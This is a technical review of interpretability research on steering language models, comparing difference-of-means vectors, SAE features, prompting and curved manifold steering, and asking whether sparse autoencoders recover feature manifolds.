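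The formula fits well. For strengths left out of the fit, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities across five personas. The correlations were about as high for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take to raise the probability above 50 per cent at a given strength, with a correlation of 0.97.

The formula holds only within a limited range of steering strengths. For Llama 3.1 8B, strengths had to stay between −3 and 3 for three of the personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. At larger strengths, the answers drifted towards an equal split between yes and no, even after a long prompt full of examples. Steering usually worked at only one layer or a few, so Bigelow and colleagues first searched for the best one. The formula also describes averages over many prompts better than it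 describes single responses. In one model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that this model may represent the concept nonlinearly, that their vector may have been poor, or that the model may not represent the concept at all.

Nearly all their concepts also have just two values, the persona and its absence. Any two points lie on a line, so a test with two values can't show whether a concept's values are ordered or lie on a curve. The results are good evidence that steering along a straight line suits on/off concepts, but not that it suits concepts with more values, such as weekdays.

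### The dispute over SAE features

If linear steering works this well with a difference of means, one might expect it to work with SAE features too. In January 2025, Wu and colleagues reported that it mostly didn't. They took 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, using the automatically generated labels that the website Neuronpedia publishes for SAE features. Each method steered the model while it answered ten ordinary instructions per concept. A language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), for following the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

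$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero.

Two outputs in *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), which used the same scoring, show how strict it is. When steered with an "alcohol" feature, the model correctly gave the French for "good evening" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. This output scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, or 1.5 overall. When steered with a "China" feature and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing. The concept was clearly present, but the output scored zero because it did not follow the instruction.

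Averaged over the four layers, prompting scored 0.894, the difference of means 0.239 and SAE features 0.165. The scores for the larger model, together with those from a later rerun, were:

| Method (Gemma 2 9B) | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a few extra weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained vector) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
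| SAE feature, original benchmark | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature, rerun | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE feature, rerun, after selection | 0.546 | 0.470 |

ReFT-r1 is the most informative row on geometry. It trains a vector on labelled examples, both to detect a concept and to steer towards it, then adds that vector the same way difference of means does. Its steering score averaged 0.543 over the four layers. A linear probe, a vector trained only to detect the concept, was just as accurate at detection but scored only 0.098 at steering. These methods all push activations in a straight line, so the gap between them comes from the choice of vector. Wu and colleagues also tried steering with the SAE feature that best detected each concept in labelled text, but this worked slightly worse than using the feature with the matching label. They attribute the SAEs' poor results partly to the labels, which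 often describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, blame the choice of features. They distinguish features that detect something in the input from features that change the output. To find the tokens a feature should promote, they project its decoder direction onto the model's vocabulary and take the top 20. The feature's output score measures how much the most likely of those tokens rises in probability and rank when they strongly amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". One feature fires on the word "primary" but has an output score near zero. At high strength it makes the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". At the right strength, a "hair" feature with a high output score produces a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

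Features with high output scores are mostly in later layers, and few features score highly both as detectors and as controls. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1, the AxBench scores rose to 0.546 and 0.470. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement over the figures Wu and colleagues published. But their own rerun without selection had already scored higher than those figures, possibly because they sampled different instructions or because the judge is unstable. Selection improved on the rerun by 86 and 21 per cent. It doesn't help users steer towards concepts whose features were removed, and the selected scores average over only the features that were kept, while the other methods had to steer towards every concept.

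Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels instead. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball", and looked for SAE features whose activity predicted a tag. They dropped rare tags and features with very low output scores, kept the 50 best matches per forum, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Steering still scored below prompting.

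Prompting also improved with the new labels, so some of the gain may reflect easier concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that on the concept rating alone, their features nearly matched prompting, whereas random features with their Neuronpedia labels did not. Better tuning probably explains less of the gain than their account suggests, because they describe AxBench as using one strength for all features, while Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen also could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a public set of SAEs. Even for Gemma, they call feature steering "controlled" damage and think it more useful for checking what a feature means than for controlling a deployed model.

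Interpretable features are not reliably good for steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They gave each SAE an interpretability score, based on whether a language model could describe its features well enough to predict which texts would activate them, and a steering score from the AxBench procedure. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.30. This means the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The agreement was strongest for the sparsest SAEs and disappeared for the densest.

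Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised the average steering score on Gemma 2 9B from 0.142 to 0.289, compared with 0.255 for selection by output score, and the gains were larger on the two smaller models. These scores are probably somewhat too high, because they tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept whichever steered best. They also report that the link between interpretability and utility vanishes after selection. But the correlation they base this on, −0.07, is between interpretability and the percentage improvement from selection. It shows that more interpretable SAEs don't gain more from selection, but not that interpretability is irrelevant to how well the selected features steer.

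These results matter for manifolds too, because Dooms and Gauderis chose their shapes by looking at plots. A shape that is easy to interpret may be no better for steering than an SAE feature that is easy to label.

### How straight steering fails

The most familiar failure is incoherent text. In AxBench, raising the steering strength lowered the instruction-following rating for every method. At the earlier layers, the concept rating rose and then fell, so beyond a certain strength, stronger steering made the model worse at both expressing the concept and following instructions.

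Side effects appear even at low strengths. Duan studied 300 SAE features in each of four models, adding one unit of a feature's decoder direction at the last token of many texts. To measure consistency, Duan recorded how steering changed the scores of all possible next tokens for each text, then took the absolute cosine similarity between that change and the average change over all texts. A value of 1 would mean that the feature always changed the scores along the same line.

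Duan also trained a simple predictor to pick features that should steer cleanly, using only facts available before steering, such as how close a feature's decoder direction is to those of other features. On new texts, the features it picked had an average consistency of 0.88 in Pythia 70M and 0.61 in GPT-2 small, but only 0.22 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.17 in Gemma 2 2B. The models also used different kinds of SAE, so these results don't show that consistency falls with size. Still, in the two larger models, adding the same vector had quite different effects in different texts.

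This seems to conflict with the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, in which steering shifts the log odds by the same amount on every input, but both results could hold because they measure different things. Bigelow and colleagues averaged over prompts and looked at a single yes-or-no answer, while Duan compared changes across the whole vocabulary. A vector could shift one answer reliably and have erratic effects on everything else. Duan's approximation allows for such variation because the gradient $\nabla\phi(h)$ depends on the activation, so the response to a small step can be linear for each text and still differ between texts.

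Duan also measured how many SAE features in a later layer moved noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, features that the predictor rated clean disturbed about a quarter fewer other features than those it rated messy. Screening can therefore reduce side effects, but no single warning sign worked everywhere. The best warning sign was crowded decoder directions in GPT-2 small and the size of a feature's direct effect on the output tokens in Llama 3.1 8B.

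Steering vectors also transfer unreliably. Duan cites earlier work by Turner and colleagues and by Panickssery and colleagues for the finding that vectors can fail to generalise across prompts and behaviours. Jørgensen and Hansen's trouble with Llama 3.1 8B was different, because a recipe for finding vectors did not carry over from one model to another.

### Wrong shape or wrong vector

One explanation for these failures is that a concept's values lie on a curve, so steering in a straight line moves activations out of the region the model normally uses, and steering harder moves them further out. The rival explanation is that steering in a straight line would work if researchers chose better directions or strengths.

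So far the evidence for poor choices is more direct. In AxBench, the score for adding a single vector ranged from 0.098 to 0.543 depending on how Wu and colleagues trained it. Selecting features helped in two independent studies. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with SAE features, but the model closely followed difference-of-means vectors in tests by Bigelow and colleagues. Those tests used yes-or-no questions, which are easier than free text. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that no existing method of ranking features gave steadily better results as more of the top-ranked features were used. Past some point, features with little or even negative effect outweighed the useful ones.

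The breakdown at high strengths would happen whether the feature were curved or perfectly straight, because a large enough push takes any feature beyond the values it had during training. The remaining gap between steering and prompting is also weak evidence of curvature, because a prompt can influence every layer and developers train these models to follow prompts.

Both explanations can be true at once. If an SAE covers a curve with many local features, as in tiling, each feature may be a poor steering vector because the concept is curved. AxBench can't settle this, since it scores whether a concept appears in an answer, not whether it takes a chosen value. A fair test needs a concept with ordered values, such as the weekdays, and a straight path tuned in direction and strength as carefully as the curved one.

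## How moving along a curve differs from adding a vector

Weekdays allow such a comparison, because a path from Monday to Thursday ought to pass through Tuesday and Wednesday. Wurgaft and colleagues computed straight and curved paths between days in Llama 3.1 8B. Their procedure for the curved path, which they call manifold steering, has seven steps:

1. Run the model on every question in the task and save the activation at the last token. They used layer 28 of 32.
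2. Reduce the activations from 4,096 dimensions to 64 with principal component analysis (PCA).
3. Average the reduced activations for each answer to get the centroids.
4. Give each centroid an intrinsic coordinate. For ages and letters, this is its place in the sequence. For weekdays and months, it is the centroid's angle in the plane of the first two principal components.
5. Fit the cubic spline $s$ through the centroids. For weekdays and months the curve closes on itself, and for ages and letters it has two ends.
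6. Read the start coordinate $u_0$ from the starting activation $h_0$, and choose the target coordinate $u_1$.
7. For a series of values of $t$ between 0 and 1, compute a point on the curve, write it into the model, and let the remaining layers run.

The two paths are

$$\pi_{\text{curve}}(t) = s\big((1-t)u_0 + t u_1\big), \qquad \pi_{\text{line}}(t) = (1-t)h_0 + t h_1.$$

Linear steering averages two activations. Manifold steering averages two coordinates and then finds the activation that belongs to the result.

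On a loop, the target coordinate also sets the direction of travel. If Monday is at 0, Sunday is at both 6 and −1. Steering from Monday to 6 moves the activation forwards through the rest of the week, while steering to −1 moves it back one day.

Reading the start coordinate is easy in these experiments, because every path starts at a centroid. The activation from a single prompt will usually lie near the curve and not on it, so a user would first have to find the nearest point $s(u_0)$. Writing $s(u_1)$ into the model would then discard the gap between the activation and the curve. One way to keep the gap is to use

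$$h' = h + s(u_1) - s(u_0).$$

In this form, manifold steering also adds a vector, but the vector depends on the starting activation. *Curveball Steering* (2026) gets a similar dependence by using kernel PCA, a nonlinear version of PCA. It moves activations in the kernel PCA coordinates and maps them back, so the size of the resulting step varies with the starting position.

### The rest of the activation

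The spline has 64 dimensions and the activation has 4,096. Let $P$ be the matrix that projects an activation onto the 64 principal components. The edited activation is then

$$h' = h + P^\top\big(\pi(t) - Ph\big),$$

which is equivalent to the formula that Oozeer and colleagues give. It removes the prompt's own values for the 64 components and inserts the path's values. The other 4,032 dimensions keep what the prompt put there.

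Those dimensions may hold information that later layers need, such as the form of the question, which is a reason to leave them unchanged. But they may also hold a second trace of the original answer, in which case later layers receive conflicting signals, Thursday from one part of the activation and Saturday from another. Replacing the whole activation removes the conflict but also overwrites everything specific to the prompt.

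Published comparisons replace different amounts of the activation for different methods. Wurgaft and colleagues replace only the 64 components when they follow the curve, but the whole activation when they follow the straight line. Oozeer and colleagues replace only the 64 components for both the line and the spline, but all 4,096 dimensions for their own method. They acknowledge that this difference accounts for part of their method's advantage in reaching the target.

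For weekdays, the mismatch in the first comparison may not matter much. Wurgaft and colleagues list 49 weekday questions, and 49 points can vary in at most 48 dimensions. If they fitted the PCA to those questions alone, its subspace contains every difference between the prompts, and the remainder is the same for every prompt. The ages task has 909 questions, so the remainder can differ between prompts in that task.

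### Seven days on a loop: a constructed example

The following example contains no data from a model. Suppose the activation for position $u$ in the week is

$$s(u) = (\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos 2\theta,\ \sin 2\theta,\ \cos 3\theta,\ \sin 3\theta), \qquad \theta = \frac{2\pi u}{7}.$$

The first pair of numbers goes round a circle once a week, the second pair twice and the third pair three times. To score a day, the example takes the dot product of the activation with that day's own point. A day $d$ steps away from the activation's position then scores

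$$K(d) = \cos\frac{2\pi d}{7} + \cos\frac{4\pi d}{7} + \cos\frac{6\pi d}{7}.$$

This gives $K(0) = 3$ and $K = -0.5$ for every other day. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At Monday's point, Monday has a probability of 85 per cent and each other day has 2.6 per cent.

Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, Monday and Thursday each score 1.25, the average of 3 and −0.5. Tuesday and Wednesday score −0.5 at every point on the line. Monday therefore scores highest in the first half and Thursday in the second, and the probability shifts from Monday to Thursday, skipping the days between them. Wurgaft and colleagues call this "teleportation" and report it in Llama.

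Halfway along the curve, the position is $u = 1.5$. Tuesday and Wednesday are each half a step away and score about 1.75, while Monday and Thursday score about −1.3. Along the whole path, the highest-scoring day changes from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday, and then to Thursday.

Now keep only the first cosine, so that the loop becomes a flat circle, and triple the scores so that a day at its own point still scores 3. The halfway probabilities in the two cases, in per cent, are:

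| Day | Loop, straight line | Loop, curve | Circle, straight line | Circle, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 35 | 2 | 15 | 6 |
| Tuesday | 6 | 40 | 23 | 44 |
| Wednesday | 6 | 40 | 23 | 44 |
| Thursday | 35 | 2 | 15 | 6 |
| Friday | 6 | 7 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Saturday | 6 | 3 | 7 | 0.1 |
| Sunday | 6 | 7 | 8 | 0.5 |

On the circle, the straight line keeps the days in order but flattens the distribution. Its midpoint lies in the right direction, between Tuesday and Wednesday, but at only 0.22 of the circle's radius, so all the scores shrink towards zero. Rescaling each point to the full radius would put the path on the circle, but it would still pass through the middle too quickly, with Tuesday scoring highest for 14 per cent of the way instead of a third.

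Stretching doesn't help on the six-dimensional loop, because it raises the scores of Monday and Thursday further and Tuesday still scores the same as Saturday. The jump therefore comes from how the loop bends into extra dimensions, not from its being closed. This is a reason to take seriously the up-and-down weave that Modell and colleagues saw in the weekday loop, which a two-dimensional plot would hide.

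The straight path can also make unrelated words more likely. If we add a word to the example that scores 1.5 everywhere, it has a probability of 16 per cent at Monday's point and at Thursday's. Halfway along the straight line, it is the most likely word, at 31 per cent. Halfway along the curve, it has 24 per cent and is less likely than Tuesday and Wednesday. The straight path also gives probability to tokens that aren't weekdays in *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, an interactive demonstration of the Llama experiment by the interpretability company Goodfire.

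Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that when the output scores are linear in the activation, as they are in a language model's final layer, moving in a straight line between two activations favours outputs that are reasonably likely at both ends. If an output has probability $p_0$ at one end and $p_1$ at the other, its probability at the midpoint is proportional to $\sqrt{p_0 p_1}$.

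On the circle, Tuesday has a probability of 19 per cent at Monday's point and 1.5 per cent at Thursday's. Monday has 59 per cent at its own point but only 0.2 per cent at Thursday's, so the product of its probabilities is smaller and Tuesday overtakes it. On the loop, Tuesday has 2.6 per cent at both points, while Monday has 85 per cent at its own and 2.6 per cent at Thursday's, so Monday stays ahead. The same rule can also favour generic words. Between a context that calls for "Paris" and one that calls for "Berlin", Park and colleagues found that both names lost probability near the midpoint while "the" and "called" gained. At layer 28 the rule is only a rough guide, because the layers above it are nonlinear.

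The calendar order of the curve in this example is an assumption. In six dimensions, all seven centroids are exactly 2.65 apart, so Thursday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is. One could draw an equally smooth loop through them in any other order, and following it would move the probability through the days in that order just as well, because a path through Tuesday's centroid will naturally produce "Tuesday". Real centroids contain more information than this, and Wurgaft and colleagues could read the order of the weekdays from the first two principal components.

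### The same endpoints

At $t = 0$ both formulas give $h_0$, and at $t = 1$ both give $h_1$. Someone who only wants the model to answer "Thursday" can go straight to Thursday's centroid and has no use for a curve. Any advantage of manifold steering must lie between the ends. (The ends coincide only in the part of the activation that both methods replace, so experiments that treat the rest differently can still find a gap there.)

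A method that moves in straight lines can also use the labels between the endpoints, by following a chain of short lines from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. This passes through each day in order without a spline. In the six-dimensional example, Tuesday and Wednesday have 35 per cent each halfway along this chain, compared with 40 per cent on the curve and 6 per cent on the direct line. Most of the improvement over the direct line comes from using the centroids and their order, and only a little from the curve's shape. A single line from Monday to Thursday is therefore a weak baseline for a method that uses all seven centroids.

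The curve should matter more for values without their own centroid, which occur when a quantity varies continuously. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compares a centroid-to-centroid vector with a fitted spline for one such quantity, the mean $\mu$ of the model's predicted distribution, between 300 and 700.

### Steering as a shortest path

Wurgaft and colleagues also describe each way of steering as the shortest path between two activations under a different measure of length. A Riemannian metric provides the measure. It assigns a matrix $G(h)$ to every activation $h$, and a small step $\delta$ from $h$ has squared length $\delta^\top G(h)\,\delta$. Adding up the steps gives the length of a path:

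$$L(\pi) = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\dot\pi(t)^\top\, G(\pi(t))\, \dot\pi(t)}\; dt,$$

where $\dot\pi(t)$ is the path's velocity. The shortest path, or geodesic, bends around regions where $G$ makes steps expensive.

| Metric | $G(h)$ | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | $I$ | the two endpoints |
| Density-based | $(\alpha e^{-E(h)} + \beta)^{-1} I$ | enough unlabelled activations to estimate where they are dense |
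| Output pullback | $J^\top g J + \epsilon I$ | the model's output probabilities and their derivatives |

Under the flat metric, every step has its ordinary length and the shortest path is a straight line. In the six-dimensional example, the line from Monday to Thursday has length 2.65 and the curve has length 10.1. For the curve to be the shorter path, a metric has to weight distance along the line at least 3.8 times as heavily as distance along the curve.

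#### Density

The density-based metric makes steps count as longer in regions where activations are rare. Here $E(h)$ is an energy that is low where the data are dense, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the range of $G$. The formula comes from *Follow the Energy, Find the Path*, by Bethune, Vigouroux and colleagues (2025), who chose the constants so that $G$ is about $I$ near the data and about $1000\,I$ in empty regions. Because length scales with the square root of $G$, a step through an empty region counts as about 32 times its ordinary length. That would be more than enough to make the curve shorter than the line in the example, if activations lay all along the curve and the line ran through an empty region.

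This metric requires no labels, but estimating a density in thousands of dimensions is hard. Bethune and colleagues train a network to assign low energy to real samples and higher energy to samples the network generates. They applied this method to synthetic points and images, not to language models. Wurgaft and colleagues use the density metric to interpret manifold steering, but in their experiments they just follow the spline.

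A density metric and a spline can give different paths. If weekday activations form seven tight clusters with nothing between them, the gap between Monday and Tuesday is as empty as the gap between Monday and Thursday. If the clusters are also equally far apart, as in the example, a density metric would favour the direct line from Monday to Thursday. The spline avoids this problem by filling the gaps with unobserved points.

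#### Output distributions

The pullback metric measures a step by how much it changes the output. Let $F$ be the function computed by the remaining layers, which maps an activation to probabilities for the seven days and everything else. Its matrix of derivatives is $J$, so a small step $\delta$ changes the output by about $J\delta$. The matrix $g$ defines distance between outputs. If $F$ returns the square roots of the probabilities, $g$ is the identity, and ordinary distance between outputs corresponds to Hellinger distance, a standard distance between distributions.

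The small term $\epsilon I$ is necessary because most steps barely affect these outputs. Eight probabilities that add up to 1 can vary in only seven independent ways, while the activation has 4,096 dimensions. Without $\epsilon$, movement in the remaining directions would add nothing to a path's length, so there would be no unique shortest path.

Measuring distance between outputs is not enough to keep the days in order. In the six-dimensional example, some activation exists for every set of non-zero probabilities, so the shortest path under the Hellinger distance mixes the two end distributions directly. Halfway along, Monday and Thursday have 41 per cent each and every other day has 3.6 per cent. The path therefore skips Tuesday and Wednesday even more thoroughly than the straight line does.

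Getting an ordered path requires restricting the outputs to the behaviour manifold, the curve that the model's ordinary output distributions trace. Wurgaft and colleagues do this by fitting another spline through the average output distribution for each day, which again requires labels and an order. They pick 20 distributions along that spline and search for activations that produce them. The search starts from a straight line in the first 32 principal components and adjusts ten control points until the outputs match. It matches a chosen sequence of outputs instead of minimising length, and it never computes $J$.

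Oozeer and colleagues minimise length directly, using their trained encoder as a cheap substitute for $F$. They divide the path into short steps $\Delta_k$ and minimise

$$\sum_k \sqrt{\|J_k\Delta_k\|^2 + \epsilon\|\Delta_k\|^2},$$

where $J_k$ is the encoder's matrix of derivatives at step $k$. Unlike the spline, this metric is defined at every activation, including those far from any centroid. But it approximates distances between whole output distributions without restricting them to a behaviour curve, so its definition doesn't guarantee that a path from Monday to Thursday visits the days between.

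#### One step at a time

An output metric can also choose a direction when there is no endpoint to aim for. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, compute one from the model itself, with no fitted manifold. They measure the change in the output by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a small step is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^\top H J.$$

$J$ contains the derivatives of the final layer's activation, and $H$ is the covariance of the vectors that turn that activation into token scores, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. Apart from a constant factor, this is the local form of the Hellinger measure, computed over the whole vocabulary instead of eight categories.

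The user supplies a linear probe for a concept, built from word pairs such as "run" and "runs". If $q$ is the gradient of the probe's score at the activation being steered, the step that raises the score by $\rho$ while changing the output least is

$$\delta = \rho\,\frac{G^{-1}q}{q^\top G^{-1} q}.$$

In practice they add a small multiple of $I$ to $G$ so that the inverse exists. In the flat case, $G = I$ and the step is along $q$.

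For example, suppose $G$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, with $q = (1, 1)$ and $\rho = 0.1$. The flat step is $(0.05, 0.05)$ and disturbs the output by 0.126. The step chosen with $G$ is about $(0.001, 0.099)$. It raises the score by the same amount but disturbs the output by only 0.005, because nearly all of the step is in the direction that hardly affects the output. Wang, Zhao and colleagues recompute the direction after each step, so the path can bend. Their method makes a concept stronger or weaker with little disturbance, but it doesn't give the order of the concept's values.

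*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) gives another reason to measure steps by their effect on outputs. If one coordinate of the activations is doubled and the weights that multiply it are halved, the model's behavior does not change. Ordinary distances between activations do change, but distances measured by outputs stay the same. In tests of small steps on 11 models, the median ratio of the measured KL divergence to the quadratic formula's prediction was 1.000.

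This objection applies more to choosing directions than to drawing paths between known points. After a coordinate is doubled, the straight line between two activations is still the straight line between them. A cubic spline through the centroids is rescaled along with them, as long as the intrinsic coordinates stay fixed. But doubling a coordinate can change which directions PCA keeps, how long a path is under the density metric, and which way a flat step along a probe's gradient points.

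## Whether sparse autoencoders recover a manifold whole

The splines in these comparisons run through centroids that researchers computed from known answers. If an ordinary SAE represented each curve with a small, recognisable set of features, researchers would not need those answers, and they could steer along a discovered manifold by changing a few features together. In April 2026 Bhalla and colleagues looked for such sets in Llama 3.1 8B and mostly did not find them. Their SAEs reconstructed curved concepts well, but from many overlapping features.

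### What counts as capture

Bhalla and colleagues start from a model of activations that they call an additive mixture of manifolds. An activation is a sum of points, one from each of a few manifolds:

$$h = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i,$$

where $S$ is the small set of concepts present in the input. The activation for a Tuesday in a formal letter might be a point on the weekday loop plus a point on a curve for formality. This is close to the multidimensional linear representation hypothesis, with a feature's strength and value merged into one point $m_i$. Bhalla and colleagues use the model as a setting in which to prove things and don't claim that real networks satisfy it.

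Suppose the smallest flat space that contains a manifold has $k$ dimensions (two for a circle). An SAE captures the manifold at precision $\varepsilon$ if one fixed set $S^*$ of at most $k$ features rebuilds every point on it:

$$\Big\| m - \sum_{i \in S^*} z_i(m)\, d_i \Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } m \in \mathcal{M}.$$

The set has to be small, and it has to be the same set everywhere on the manifold.

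A theorem in the same paper guarantees capture under three conditions. First, $k$ of the SAE's features span exactly the manifold's flat space. Second, no two features in the dictionary point in similar directions, meaning that the absolute cosine similarity of every pair is below $1/(2k-1)$, which is 1/3 for a circle and 1/5 for a shape in three dimensions. Third, the SAE reconstructs the manifold with little error. Features outside the set of $k$ can then contribute only a little, so dropping them adds an error about as large as the existing reconstruction error.

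The theorem's conditions already contain much of its conclusion. The first assumes that a suitable group exists, and the second excludes any dictionary that spaces features closely along a curve. The theorem also describes an idealised procedure that searches for the right features and can give them negative strengths, whereas an SAE's encoder works in one pass and its ReLU prevents negative strengths. The lack of negative strengths matters even for a circle centred on the origin. Two features with non-negative strengths reach only the wedge between their directions, so a real SAE needs at least three features in the plane of the circle. Any three directions in a plane include two with an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, which is above the limit of 1/3. The theorem usefully defines the ideal, but it doesn't predict what a trained SAE will do.

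### Three ways to cover a circle

Suppose again that the weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle zero, and that negative strengths are allowed for now.

Under capture, two perpendicular features represent the point at angle $\theta$ on the circle with strengths $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. Monday is $(1, 0)$, Tuesday is $(0.62, 0.78)$ and Wednesday is $(-0.22, 0.97)$. Neither feature stands for a particular day, but plotting one strength against the other shows the whole circle.

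Tiling replaces the two shared features with many local ones. In its clean form, which Bhalla and colleagues call shattering, seven features might each point at one day, with only Tuesday's active on Tuesday. These features are easy to label. A point halfway between Monday and Tuesday lies 0.43 from anything a single feature can produce, so the SAE either leaves that error or activates both neighbouring features. A longer curve needs more features, even if it stays in the same plane.

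In dilution, many features tile the manifold redundantly. Suppose 20 features point at positions 18 degrees apart around a circle, and each is active within 45 degrees of its direction. Five features are then active at each of the 20 positions, with a strength of about 0.22 each. Adjacent positions share most of their active features, so deleting one feature does little harm at any position. Bhalla and colleagues describe diluted groups as often having about ten times as many features as the flat space requires.

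An SAE can reconstruct the days accurately in all three ways, so reconstruction error doesn't distinguish them. The measure that does is restricted $R^2$. It keeps only the $n$ features that best explain a manifold, sets the rest to zero, and asks how much of the manifold's variance survives:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \|m_j - \hat m_j^{(n)}\|^2}{\sum_j \|m_j - \bar m\|^2}.$$

Here $\hat m_j^{(n)}$ is the reconstruction of point $m_j$ from the $n$ features and $\bar m$ is the average point. With $n = 2$, the idealised circles above score 1 under capture, 0.29 under shattering (two days out of seven) and 0.18 under dilution.

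### Known shapes in 128 dimensions

Bhalla and colleagues first tried the measure on synthetic data. They took eight kinds of shape (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments) in six variants each, and rescaled all 48 to the same typical size so that none would dominate training. They placed each shape in its own random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and made each data point by adding together points from four shapes. They trained SAEs with 512 features on two million of these data points, allowing between 3 and 25 features to be active at once.

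When the fewest active features were allowed, unrelated shapes shared features and were split into pieces. Allowing somewhat more produced compact groups that each spanned one shape, and allowing the most produced dilution. Restricted $R^2$ peaked near four active features. This is surprisingly few, because the shapes need about 2.6 dimensions each on average, and capturing four at once should therefore take ten or eleven features. The peak is probably the best compromise rather than complete capture. The pattern of joint activity separated the shapes most cleanly at 8 to 16 active features, closer to the expected number.

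The test is also easy in one respect, because the 48 shapes need only 126 dimensions in total (counting one for a line segment) and the space has 128. As Bhalla and colleagues define it, superposition begins only when the shapes need more dimensions than the space has. The shapes still interfere because their random subspaces overlap, but a language model presumably packs its concepts much more tightly.

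### Dilution in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues wrote prompts for nine concepts, including colours, temperatures, ages, days and years, and saved the activation at the last token in layer 19 of 32. They trained SAEs with 32,768 or 65,536 features on 500 million tokens of general text. The five types of SAE differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features: a penalty on total strength, a learned threshold (JumpReLU), a fixed number per token (TopK), a fixed average over a batch (BatchTopK), and a BatchTopK variant with nested dictionaries (Matryoshka). They listed 25 SAEs and included the 16 that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance in the activations.

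No compact groups appeared. Averaged over concepts and SAEs, restricted $R^2$ kept rising as features were added and levelled off only when their number was well above the dimension of each concept's flat space. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds. Some of the excess arises because feature strengths can't be negative, so covering both directions of an axis takes two features, but this would at most double the count. The averaging is a bigger limitation because it could hide a concept or an SAE type that does better than the rest.

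Plots of single features are consistent with the average. The team sampled points in the three-dimensional space around the weekday loop and coloured each point by its strongest feature. The space divided into separate regions for different days, and the boundaries between them depended on the type of SAE.

Tuning curves, a tool from neuroscience, plot a cell's response against the value of a stimulus. Here they plot a feature's strength against the year. Most SAEs had some features that peaked every ten years, at a particular last digit, and others that encoded the decade. A feature for years ending in 7 is active at many separate places along the manifold, so these features don't quite tile it. The tokenizer may be partly responsible. Llama 3 splits numbers into groups of at most three digits, so the last token of "1987" is "7". Raising the feature for years ending in 7 on 1983 would at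 best produce 1987 without passing through the years between.

Different SAEs also split the same concept into different features. Bhalla and colleagues found that decoder directions matched poorly from one SAE to another, but that the arrangement of a concept's points, as described by their feature strengths, matched well. Dooms and colleagues had already found a similar contrast in bilinear autoencoders, where individual latents matched poorly but the subspaces they span matched well. This suggests that the geometry comes from the model, while the particular features depend partly on chance in training.

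### Whether larger dictionaries would help

A larger dictionary could make matters worse. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as the division of a budget. An SAE with $N$ features assigns $n_i$ of them to concept $i$, which appears with probability $p_i$ and leaves a loss of $L_i(n_i)$. Training then minimises

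$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs only one feature to represent a concept that is simply present or absent, so it can use its spare features for rarer concepts. But it can keep using more features on a curve, because each extra one lets it tile the curve more finely. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on a circle alone, the loss kept falling as they added dozens of features. For some hollow spheres in higher dimensions, it kept falling up to at least 10,000 features.

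Suppose the $i$-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on each concept falls as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of features assigned to it. If $\beta < \alpha$, the number of concepts that receive any features grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, where $N$ is the dictionary size. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as large covers only five times as many concepts. In one simulation, the most common concept was a manifold and the rest were simple on/off concepts. The SAE used nearly all of its 100 million features on the manifold and discovered only 3 million concepts.

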